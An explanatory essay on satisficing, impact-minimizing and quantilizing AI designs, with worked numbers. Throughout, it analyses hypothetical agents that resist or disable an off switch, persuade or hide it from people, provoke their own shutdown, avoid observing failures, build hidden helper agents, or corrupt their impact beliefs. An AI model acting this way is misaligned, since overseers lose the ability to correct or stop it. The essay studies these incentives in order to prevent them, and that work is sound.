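| Probability that someone uses the switch | Ten buckets | Twenty buckets | Cheapest plan that qualifies and leaves the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.960 | 0.990 | ten buckets |
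| 1% | 0.950 | 0.980 | ten buckets |
| 3% | 0.931 | 0.960 | twenty buckets |
| 10% | 0.864 | 0.891 | none |

If people are more than 5 percent likely to use the switch, even an otherwise perfect plan fails the requirement unless the broomstick makes them less likely to stop it. It has to persuade them not to use the switch, hide it or disable it. It may also do this at a lower probability if that saves effort. Suppose disabling the switch takes as much effort as carrying two buckets. If people are 3 percent likely to use it, the broomstick disables it and carries ten buckets, for a total effort of 12, instead of carrying twenty.

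A reader raised the same point about an opponent who tries to stop the agent from succeeding. An agent with a fixed threshold does little while it can easily meet the threshold, but it would use everything it had against such an opponent. As with obstacles in the Mars example, there is no limit to how much it would give up for a given increase in the probability of success. Stuart Armstrong agreed that this is the behaviour to avoid. He wanted the threshold to depend on how hard the task is, since people usually look at a problem before deciding what result to accept. The designer would then have to specify how far the threshold may fall when someone tries to switch the agent off.

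When a shutdown is unlikely, a priced agent is more willing to resist it than a success-constrained agent. With V = 100 and a 1 percent chance of a shutdown, the priced agent would accept a cost of up to about 0.96 to prevent it, while the success-constrained agent has no reason to resist. The success-constrained agent becomes the more dangerous of the two when people are likely to use the switch and resisting has a high cost. Unfortunately, people are most likely to use the switch when something has gone wrong.

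Whether the broomstick may give way to someone reaching for the switch also depends on when the requirement applies. A total constraint allows a policy of giving way to anyone who reaches for it, as long as this happens rarely enough. Under a conditional constraint, giving way violates the requirement once the broomstick sees a hand approaching the switch, however unlikely that was beforehand.

Changing the definition of success can give the broomstick a reason to get itself switched off. If being switched off counts as success, the broomstick has no reason to resist, but it has a reason to provoke someone into using the switch, since that may take less effort than carrying ten buckets. If the designer counts only runs in which nobody uses the switch, the broomstick can raise its success rate by getting itself switched off when things go badly. Suppose a lazy plan works in 60 of 100 runs,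 and the broomstick arranges a shutdown in 37 of the 40 runs that would have failed. It then succeeds in 60 of the remaining 63 runs, or 95.2 percent.

A separate, very strict limit on interfering with the switch looks better, because success still means a full cauldron. It resembles the limit on collisions for the warehouse vehicle. If the broomstick can't meet both limits, it should report this and let a person decide. A cap on effort wouldn't be enough, since disabling a switch may take little effort. It is difficult to define interference so that it includes persuasion and concealment as well as cutting a wire.

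### Whose 95 percent?

Besides being overconfident, an agent that estimates its own probability of success might act to keep the estimate high instead of keeping the cauldron full. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reply considered a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. Once it reached the threshold, it would blind itself or turn itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate.

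After ten buckets, for example, the broomstick believes with probability 0.96 that the cauldron is full. If it looked again, it would find a leak one time in 25 and have to carry more water. Closing its eyes takes no effort, so it prefers not to look. Blau's planner preferred not to learn the demand for the same reason.

A total constraint removes this incentive. The broomstick estimates once, before it starts, how likely the whole policy is to leave a full cauldron. Planning to close its eyes later doesn't raise that estimate. Nor does planning to tamper with its own memory, provided that success is defined by the water in the cauldron rather than by what the broomstick will later believe.

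But a broomstick under a total constraint may see the leak and leave it unrepaired, because its policy already allowed for failure in 4 percent of runs and repairs take effort. For filling a cauldron, this seems a much safer fault, since somebody can notice the half-empty cauldron and give the order again. An agent that avoids observing its results and protects its off switch is harder to correct.

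Neither kind of constraint corrects an agent that sincerely overestimates its probability of success. Someone else can check the estimate, but the agent then has to satisfy the checker, whose approval is another proxy for success.

### Harm that costs nothing

Minimizing effort protects people only if harming them takes extra effort. A reader of *Defining a limited satisficer* pointed out that making ten paperclips and killing everyone may take almost the same effort as just making the paperclips. If the two plans take equal effort, the agent chooses whichever its search finds first. If the harmful plan takes slightly less effort, an agent that minimizes only effort chooses that one.

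Vaniver's n(x) includes harmful side effects, but the designer still has to identify and measure them. The same reader compared the problem to a ten-dimensional shape in which only two dimensions affect the result. The other eight can take almost any value, and accepting a result close to the best lets them vary even more. So a more modest goal doesn't by itself protect anything it leaves out.

A reader of the 2011 post was more hopeful about giving the agent many requirements. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, and the more of them the agent has to keep at an acceptable level, the harder it is to ruin one that the designer forgot. Stuart Armstrong replied that such an agent is still an ordinary satisficer, because its requirements can be combined into a single requirement that the smallest margin above any threshold be positive on average. This is formally correct, but the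 extra requirements still exclude many harmful plans. They protect least against an agent that searches for plans they fail to exclude.

He also suggested testing the agent by giving it hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort or resources to use, and seeing whether it uses them. This would expose an agent that is harmless only because causing harm takes too much effort or too many resources. But the test would not meet Taylor and colleagues' standard if it worked only while the agent couldn't tell that the powers were hypothetical.

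### Agents that aim for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project on agents that have no quantity to maximize. The designer gives them aspirations, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. SatisfIA distinguishes this from satisficing, in which more of some quantity is still better and the agent merely stops early. Many policies usually meet an aspiration, and the agent chooses safer ones from among them.

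Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for such agents. A designer could ask for a full cauldron with a probability between 0.95 and 1 and a flooded workshop with a probability between 0 and 0.001. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It uses its model of the world to estimate a range of average results that it can still achieve.
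2. It picks one action freely, and others that would shift the results in different directions.
3. It chooses among these actions at random, with odds that keep the average result within the aspiration and make the free action as likely as possible.
4. It acts, observes the new situation, and adjusts the aspiration to one that it can still meet there.

Suppose the aspiration is an average of 90 litres, and the only actions bring 100 litres or 60. The agent brings 100 litres with probability 0.75 and 60 otherwise. If the agent's model of the world is correct, the algorithm guarantees the average, but the owner still finds only 60 litres one time in four. The researchers suggest preferring actions that make the results less variable.

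They also propose safety criteria for choosing the actions in step 2. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another compares the agent's behaviour with a default, such as what people normally do.

Minimizing a safety criterion could be as dangerous as maximizing any other imperfect measure. The agent therefore gives each action a loss based on the criteria and chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−β × loss). A larger β favours low losses more strongly. For three actions, the probabilities are:

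| β | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |

At β = 10, the agent is practically a minimizer again. At β = 1, it rarely takes the worst action, but over 100 such choices it has a 74 percent chance of taking it at least once. Dima and colleagues argue that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Whether that is true depends on how many of the available actions are harmful. If there were 100 actions with a loss of 5, the agent would take one of them 57 percent of the time, even at β = 1.

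The algorithm by itself also doesn't make the agent accept a shutdown. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that someone reaches for the switch. If that happens, the broomstick fails if it gives way and has a 90 percent chance of success if it resists. Otherwise, it can succeed with a probability of 99.9 percent. It could always give way and still succeed 95.9 percent of the time overall. But the algorithm scales the aspiration to what is possible in each situation. When someone reaches for the switch, the broomstick still aims for a success probability of at least 86 percent, so it resists about 95 percent of the time. A second aspiration that limits resistance should prevent this, but it again requires a definition of resistance.

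Dima and colleagues' numerical tests measure only computing time, which seems to grow manageably with the number of quantities. The tests don't examine whether the safety criteria make an agent safer.

Learning agents have been harder to build. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) describes a two-month internship with Heitzig spent training agents to earn a chosen average reward. The simplest method subtracts each reward from the target. If the target is 10 and the first action happens to bring 15, the agent needs −5 from the remaining actions, which may be impossible. An agent equally likely to end with 15 or 10 would average 12.5, above its target. Rescaling the target, as in step 4 above, avoids this in theory.

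In practice, rescaling was unstable. On a simple task of repeatedly choosing among options with different rewards, the agents at first earned far too much. They then learned to avoid reward late in each run until the average matched the target, like a broomstick that overfills the cauldron and then bails it out. After a million training steps, a later version of rescaling performed as well as simple subtraction on this task and a small boat race, but it did poorly at crossing an empty grid. According to the post, these agents, like success-constrained ones, need accurate estimates of what each action will earn, not just a correct ranking.

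In newer work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an agent that has no target at which it stops. It "softly" maximizes human power, choosing actions at random but favouring those that increase that power. A person's power depends on how many different goals that person could attain, and the measure gives more weight to people with less power. Heitzig and Potham argue that the agent would follow orders and accept correction, but they leave large-scale tests to a companion paper.

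An earlier paper on the same idea, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a small simulated experiment and calls for others to try independently to make the approach fail. It lists possible side effects, including manipulation of people's beliefs and "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused". The paper leaves open whether these are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. But the agent judges this using its own model of the world, and people may be trying to pause it because they think that model is wrong.

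## Curing cancer with the least impact: choosing what to minimize

An agent that minimizes its own effort can still do great harm if the harm takes no effort. The designer could instead have it minimize its impact on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is an AI that must cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. If the designer required a probability of success of at least p, the AI would choose the plan with the least impact among those that meet this requirement.

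A natural definition compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

impact(π) = E[d(outcome of π, outcome of doing nothing)].

The distance d adds up the differences in whatever the designer chooses to measure, such as the positions of objects or the number of deaths each year. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats a penalty on such changes as a rough substitute for a full list of what the AI should leave undisturbed.

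Doing more takes more effort, but it can sometimes reduce an agent's measured impact, because that measure also depends on how the rest of the world behaves.

### Lowering the measured impact

Suppose that cancer causes 10 million of the world's 60 million deaths each year, and that d depends only on the total number of deaths. Releasing a cure lowers the total by 10 million. Releasing a cure and killing 10 million other people leaves it unchanged, so the agent prefers the second plan.

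A measure that tracks each person separately removes this incentive, because each death adds to the impact. But it also counts everything the cured patients go on to do. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this objection with an AI that builds a house. Living there would change the owner's life and career, so the AI can lower its impact by building the house and keeping the owner out.

The patients' survival doesn't cause this problem if the success event requires it. Every qualifying plan then saves roughly the same people, so their survival adds about the same impact to each plan and hardly affects the choice. The effects that come after success are harder to handle. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that follow causally from success, such as the owner's life in a house the AI builds. But if the house later collapses because it was poorly designed, that also follows from building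 it, so they suggest that the AI also ask its operator about possible effects.

The agent can also try to keep the world from changing. Small actions eventually change the weather, so it might take control of the weather to restore the course it would have followed without those actions. It might interfere with its programmers to stop them from behaving differently once they know the cure exists.

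A backup agent can completely hide an action's impact. Suppose a careful cure changes the world by 10 units and a drastic one by 100, and a second agent would carry out the drastic cure if the first did nothing. The drastic cure then has a measured impact of zero, because it would have happened anyway. The careful cure has a measured impact of at least 90, so an agent minimizing this measure would choose the drastic one. An agent could build such a backup itself.

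### Which world to compare with

"Doing nothing" can mean several things. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three comparison worlds and the problem with each:

| Comparison world | Problem |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the agent started | The agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to reverse its earlier actions, even if people now depend on them |
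| The world if the agent does nothing from now on | A self-driving car that does nothing in a bend will crash, so a crash becomes the standard |

An agent should sometimes reverse an earlier action. For example, a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again. Naiff and Goel therefore suggest that a short-term incentive to undo changes may be desirable, while a long-term one is dangerous.

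The designer also has to decide which changes count as large. Naiff and Goel repeat Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions unbalance the Earth very slightly and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. A usable measure therefore has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel hope that people will agree about impact more easily than about values, since Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

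Another approach measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. If two such goals are worth 10 and 5 to the agent when it does nothing, and 4 and 8 after the action, the impact is the total change divided by the original total, or (6 + 3)/15 = 0.6. Counting gains as well as losses discourages the agent from acquiring power. But Naiff and Goel report that the agent can avoid this penalty by creating a helper, because the measure doesn't count the helper's new abilities as the agent's. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object that such measures leave out what other people can still do. They use simple simulated grids to test a version that includes other people's abilities.

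Similarly, rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible gives it a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions, according to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The remedy is to ignore future tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy. This provably removes that reason if actions have predictable results.

### Butterfly effects

Chaos can make an impact measure useless. If every plan rearranges the whole atmosphere within weeks, all the qualifying plans end up about as far from the untouched world as possible. Their impacts are then nearly the same, so the agent has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. A simple agent might not know that its actions affect distant weather, so it would look safe in tests and become dangerous once it learned that they do.

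Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* avoids part of this problem by comparing forecasts instead of outcomes. Suppose a hurricane has a 10 percent chance of hitting Florida whether or not the AI acts, but acting reshuffles the weather completely. The chance that a hurricane hits in only one of the two cases is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent, but the difference between the two forecasts is zero. An AI that minimizes the difference between forecasts can therefore ignore effects it can't predict.

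Readers of the post disagreed about whether this was enough. One predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects. Another replied that the option of doing nothing limits the penalty the AI will accept. In Armstrong's proposal, the AI maximizes a bounded reward minus a penalty for impact. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never accept an expected penalty above 1.

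Requiring a probability of success removes that limit, because doing nothing no longer qualifies. The designer can restore the limit by capping impact, like the cap on cost in the Mars example.

Some large effects are also predictable. A reader imagined an AI that only answers yes or no to mathematical questions. It foresees that one answer will complete a proof, which will advance physics and so lead to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because the researchers would then learn that the question is important. The AI then has a reason to prevent the consequences in some other way.

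The defender of the measure proposed counting only impact within the next hour. After 30 minutes, the researchers would destroy everything in the AI's computer except its answer, which they would read once the hour was over. The critic replied that the time limit and the destruction of the computer made this arrangement safe, not the impact measure. This seems right. Such an AI could answer questions but not run a clinical trial.

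### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, develop the comparison of forecasts. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is a bounded reward for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets its weight. The comparison world is one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world possible, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

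One proposal is to describe each possible world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. The AI should leave the forecast for these facts almost unchanged. Nobody has to measure them, since the AI uses its own estimates. The hope is that an AI can't seize power without disturbing some of these facts, and that each added fact makes a loophole harder to find.

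How the designer combines the variables matters a great deal. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas bases the penalty on the largest change in the probability of any complete combination of values. If the future is equally likely to be any of a million combinations, and the AI replaces them all with a million different ones, no probability changes by more than one in a million. The formula therefore gives a tiny penalty for a completely different world if the new world is just as unpredictable. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

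They also propose measuring how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been on. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had little impact. An ideal observer might find traces of even the most cautious AI, so they measure the share of all future evidence that this observer would need to detect that it had been on.

The weight μ is difficult to choose. A designer could start with a very high weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next step down might take the AI directly from inaction to dangerous behaviour. Requiring a probability of success removes the need to search for μ, but it doesn't guarantee that a safe plan exists.

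Some tasks need a large impact, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser. Armstrong and Levinstein would use two AIs, one to calculate each coordinate. Each AI considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss whatever the AI does, so giving the correct coordinate has a low impact. This fails if the AIs can move around and see each other.

The AI also calculates its own penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if it modifies the part of itself that makes the forecasts. Naiff and Goel think an agent has a stronger incentive to corrupt its beliefs about impact than to corrupt an ordinary reward signal, because believing that its impact is low frees it to pursue its goals in the real world.

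### Slowing down for puddles

People can also tell the agent which side effects they dislike. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) minimize the side effects while keeping the agent's expected performance on its task within a certain distance of the best possible. The designer sets this distance, called the slack. The requirement is therefore on average performance rather than the probability of success.

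One of their simulated tasks is driving. Crossing a square of the map costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, with a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near. Take an invented route of 20 squares with three puddles, one of them next to a pedestrian:

| Slack | Driving cost | Penalty for splashing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
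| 2 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | 23 | 0 |

Their algorithm finds the slack needed to avoid side effects entirely. It computes the best policy twice, the second time with every harmful action forbidden, and takes the difference in cost. In this example the difference is 3, or 15 percent of the original cost. If the designer grants more slack than the agent needs for most of the improvement, the agent still uses the extra for small gains. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users may not want this trade. A vehicle with a limit on its collision risk similarly used up the permitted risk to save a little fuel.

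At first the agents didn't know that splashing was bad. They learned a penalty from simulated human feedback or from their own exploration. In the other task, the agents had to push a box across a room without dirtying a rug. The researchers used five maps of 15 by 15 squares for each task and averaged the results over 100 trials.

Asking a person roughly 500 random questions greatly reduced the side effects, whether the person gave exact penalties or rejected every harmful action. Correcting the agent during the task took even less feedback, but it requires someone to watch constantly. Learning from demonstrations was less reliable because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

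Avoiding all the side effects typically required at most 15 percent slack. The researchers also tried 40 to 100 percent of the calculated slack. More slack tended to reduce side effects, while the cost of the task changed only slightly. When every route crossed a surface the box would dirty, the agent could only choose the least bad one. A person may then do better to move the rug, which is the researchers' second method.

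The results depend on the agent perceiving the features that determine whether an action does damage. When the researchers removed the type of floor from its description of the room, it could no longer learn where pushing the box did damage. The method for learning from feedback also assumes that side effects are tolerable, appear immediately and always follow from the same action in the same situation, but the side effects of a cancer drug can be fatal and can take years to appear. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to side effects that arise when several agents interact.

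### Side effects of coding agents

Current AI agents often cause damage while completing a task, so a high success rate is little evidence that they avoid side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents completed harmless requests 95.1 percent of the time, but did so safely only 37.0 percent of the time. The benchmark's tasks are meant to expose such harm, so agents probably cause it less often in ordinary use.

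Programs can check for some of this damage. Across 201 tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts changes to stored data that the user did not authorize. This avoids having to define impact on the whole world, but it covers only the records the program inspects.

A planner can also count the changes it causes. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) keeps the goals as strict requirements and minimizes the cost of the actions plus a weight times the number of facts that differ between the start and the end. This objective would give an agent working in an office a reason to interfere with other people, because the changes they make would count too. This does not happen in standard planning problems, where only the planner's actions change anything.

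If the designer minimizes side effects without requiring success, doing nothing is usually best. *RLVP* (2026) confirmed this in training, where agents that received only penalties for violations ended with a success rate of zero in every run. Agents succeeded often, with almost no violations, when they also received a reward for the outcome, credit for following the rules and some examples of good behaviour.

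### Staying close to a reference policy

The designer can compare the agent's choices with those of a trusted reference policy, such as that of a careful researcher working on the same problem, instead of comparing the world with one the agent has not touched. The quantity to minimize is then the distance between the two policies' probabilities of making each choice.

An idea from Armstrong and Levinstein comes close to this. Suppose that one of a thousand stocks will outperform the others. The AI recommends a stock if it is on, and a random device recommends one if the AI is off. The AI's impact is measured only against worlds in which the device happened to recommend the winning stock, so a world in which the AI succeeds must look like one of those.

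A standard measure of distance between probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q(h) be the probability that the reference chooses plan h, and P(h) the probability that the agent does. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) ln(P(h)/Q(h)),

with the sum over all plans. It is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the reference, and infinite if the agent might do something that the reference never would. Armstrong and Levinstein found that they couldn't use it to compare worlds with and without the AI, because a world with the AI on has no chance of occurring when the AI is off. Comparing two policies avoids this if the reference gives some probability to every plan that the agent considers.

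Assume for now that each plan either certainly succeeds or certainly fails. Let s be the probability that the reference succeeds, with s below p, and let r be the probability that the agent does. The divergence splits into three parts:

KL(P‖Q) = [r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s))]
+ r × KL(P given success ‖ Q given success)
+ (1 − r) × KL(P given failure ‖ Q given failure).

The second and third parts can't be negative. The agent makes both of them zero by choosing among successful plans with the same relative odds as the reference, and doing the same among failing plans. The first part is zero at r = s and grows as r rises above s, so the agent chooses the smallest r that meets the requirement, which is p. The best policy is therefore

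P = p × (Q given success) + (1 − p) × (Q given failure).

Each successful plan becomes p/s times as likely as under the reference, and each failing plan becomes (1 − p)/(1 − s) times as likely. Since p is larger than s, no event becomes more than p/s times as likely as it was.

With s = 0.2 and p = 0.9, this factor is 4.5. If the reference does a particular harm once in 10,000 runs, the agent does it at most 4.5 times in 10,000, even if nobody has thought of that harm. None of the other costs gives this guarantee. But if s is one in a million, the factor is 900,000. Every successful plan might then do the harm, in which case the agent would do it about 90 percent of the time.

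The agent fails on purpose in one run out of ten, because this keeps it closer to the reference. The designer can prevent this by requiring p = 1, which raises the factor only from 4.5 to 5. This requirement was impossible to meet in the heating oil example, because no finite stock could raise the probability of success to 1.

### When success depends on luck

The guarantee is much weaker if the results of a plan are partly random. Suppose the reference nearly always prescribes an ordinary treatment that works 20 percent of the time, but once in a million cases uses a drastic treatment that always works. The reference's probability of success is again about 0.2, so the guarantee seems to be a factor of 4.5.

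But the agent can't make the ordinary treatment work more often. If it uses the drastic one with probability x, it succeeds with probability x + 0.2(1 − x). To reach 0.9, it needs x = 0.875, which makes the drastic treatment 875,000 times as likely as under the reference. The protection the requirement gives therefore depends on how often the reference chooses a plan that reliably works, not on how often the reference succeeds.

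Errors in the success test have a similar effect. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, and once in a thousand attempts passes the test without solving it. Nearly all of its passes are then false. An agent that must pass the test with probability 0.9, while staying as close to the reference as it can, will therefore pass without solving the problem about 90 percent of the time.

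Splitting a hard task into easier steps can help if someone checks the result after every step and stops the work when something looks wrong. Splitting alone doesn't help, because the factors for the steps can multiply. If a task has ten steps and the factor for each is 4.5, the factor for the whole task can reach 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million.

### Quantilizers

Taylor and colleagues describe a related design, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It starts from a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. It ranks the actions by their probability of success and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total reference probability, such as 1 percent. It then picks one at random in proportion to the reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution, so if actions drawn from that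 distribution cause average harm c, the quantilizer causes at most c/q on average.

In the formal definition given in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a quantilizer chooses among tied actions in proportion to the reference's probabilities. Under this definition, if every plan either certainly succeeds or certainly fails, the KL minimizer is a quantilizer with q = s/p. With s = 0.2 and p = 0.9, q is about 0.22.

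The designs differ in what the designer fixes. The table compares a required probability of 0.9 with a fixed fraction of 1 percent:

| Probability that the reference succeeds | Factor with p = 0.9 | Factor with q = 1% | Quantilizer's probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 900,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |

When the task is too hard for the reference, the quantilizer usually fails, while the success-constrained agent moves as far from the reference as it needs to. For a powerful agent, failing is probably the better default. A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring p = 0.9 and telling the agent to stop and report if the factor would exceed 100.

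Taylor and colleagues see choosing the reference as the main difficulty. A random action from it must be safe, yet one from its best 1 percent must be likely to solve the task. They show that quantilizing is the best strategy when the unknown harm has a small average under the reference but is otherwise distributed in the worst possible way. If harm is less common among effective actions than in this worst case, a quantilizer gives up some chance of success for protection it didn't need.

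### A reference that imitates people

The reference also has to be in a form a computer can use, so designers often use a model trained to predict what people would do. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model may not restrain an advanced agent, even if the people it imitates are trustworthy.

The problem arises in situations that the model has never seen. A cautious predictor gives a small probability to a person responding to them in some simple but strange way, even if no real person would. If that probability is one in a thousand, an agent that always responds this way adds only ln(1000), or about 6.9, to its divergence. Continuing the strange behaviour adds very little more, because once it has begun, the model gives a high probability to its continuing. The agent can also steer towards unfamiliar situations so that it can act strangely with little added divergence.

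The p/s guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it compares the agent with the model, not with the person. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for idealized learners, but they also trained a language model and found evidence that the problem could plausibly matter in practice.

They propose a more cautious imitator that considers every plausible model of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and otherwise asks the person for help. This protects against a single bad guess, but the agent will ask most often in new situations, and research on a cure involves many of them.

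### Effort, money, impact or distance

Each of these costs leaves something out, and most of them give the agent some way to influence the measurement:

| What the agent minimizes | What the cost omits | How the agent can influence the measurement | How the minimum behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own effort | Harm that takes no effort, and work by others | Delegate to helpers that the designer doesn't count | The easiest qualifying plan, however reckless |
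| Money or computing | Damage that nobody charges for | Shift the expense to others, or earn money | The cheapest qualifying plan, or endless profit-seeking if income counts |
| Impact on the world | Anything outside the chosen variables | Change the world, the comparison world or its own beliefs | Possibly great and lasting effort to hold the world in place |
| Distance from a reference | Harm that the reference also does | Move into situations where an imitator predicts badly | The reference's own successes, if luck plays no part |

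Net spending, unlike effort, can be negative. An agent that must cure cancer at the lowest net cost could keep raising the price of the cure, and keep earning money in other ways after it had met the required probability of success. Counting only the agent's spending, not its income, removes this incentive.

Computing costs are easier to measure than impact, but they also leave things out, as token counts did for language models. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of running AI agents that all completed every task with the same model and tools. The usual cost measures ignore the data the agents left on disk, which differed by a factor of 15.7. A better storage method reduced this data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 and passed all the researchers' tests of whether the data could be restored.

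Of the costs in the table, only distance from a reference limits unlisted harms without requiring a model of the whole world. It is most useful for tasks at which the reference already succeeds fairly often, such as routine laboratory work. No researcher has a one in five chance of curing cancer, so for that task the designer would have to rely on the other costs, a cap on each, and people who review the plan before the agent carries it out.
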